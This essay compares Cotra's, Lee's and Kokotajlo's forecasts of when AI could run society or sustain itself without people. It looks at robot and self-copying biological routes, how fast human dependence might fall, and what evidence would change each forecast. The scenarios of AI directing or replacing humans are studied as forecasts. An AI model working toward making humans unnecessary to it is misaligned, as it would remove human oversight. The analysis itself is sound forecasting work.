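Lee thinks AI could run a society by directing people through earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything. If his median for full self-sufficiency is 50 years, his median for this weaker milestone might be about 40 years or less. So the choice of milestone explains perhaps ten years of his disagreement with Cotra, and possibly much more, since he doesn't say how much longer than a decade the gap could be.

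He also objects to Cotra's stage with only a thousand people. He argues that if AI needed so few human bodies, it could replace them with humanoids that broke down every week and keep repairing them, so the last thousand people would soon be unnecessary.

Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. Going from 30 million to a thousand would take about 15 halvings, and getting below one would take another ten. For all 25 to happen in ten years, the number would have to halve about every five months. It wouldn't have to fall smoothly, because one good general-purpose robot could take over thousands of kinds of job at once. It might also rise at first, as companies hire people to build more chip plants and power stations.

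### Routes that bypass robots

Cotra thinks self-sufficiency could come without large numbers of robots. In her scenario, superintelligent AI in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research, and eventually design small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to justify giving this a very low probability.

She gives no separate number for it, which makes her forecast harder to assess. If the two routes are independent and self-copying biological machines have a 15% chance, a 50% total implies about a 41% chance for robots. If we thought the biological route had almost no chance in ten years, her total would fall to about 41%.

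Lee accepts that clever enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks developing a new kind of technology could take decades. Kokotajlo draws a more optimistic conclusion from Lee's comparison with birds and aircraft. He says planes are useful even though they still can't repair themselves as birds do, and robots could likewise do most jobs without matching everything a human body can do. This is a good argument for the robot route, but it doesn't help the biological one, which would require engineers to build something much more like the bird than the plane.

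Kokotajlo also points out that grass doubles in weeks and algae in hours, so a robot economy could in principle double that fast. Like Forethought's comparison with fruit flies, this doesn't show when the technology would be invented.

### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee name some of the same evidence when asked what they would look for over the next two to three years. Cotra wants graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies are making. She also wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem would be cost, which usually falls with production, but if nobody knows how, her forecast for robots would depend on an invention. She would also move her dates later if general-purpose robot software stopped improving.

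Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, what they cost and how easily owners can repair them. He would take rapid growth in their number, even if the robots were mediocre, as a sign that he was wrong. But growth alone could mislead him, because the number has already been rising fast without the robots doing much useful work. He would learn more from factories' cost and repair records.

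Cotra and Lee would interpret progress in specialised machines differently. Cotra would see it as evidence for her forecast if fixed robots and self-driving vehicles took over more of the work in mines, power stations and chip plants. Lee expects these machines to keep leaving 1 to 5% of many jobs to people. If robotics advanced rapidly but companies made few humanoids, he would become more confident that AI would keep needing people. He would change his mind if companies could put humanoids straight into a growing share of existing jobs, in which case he thinks that share could reach 100% in about a decade.
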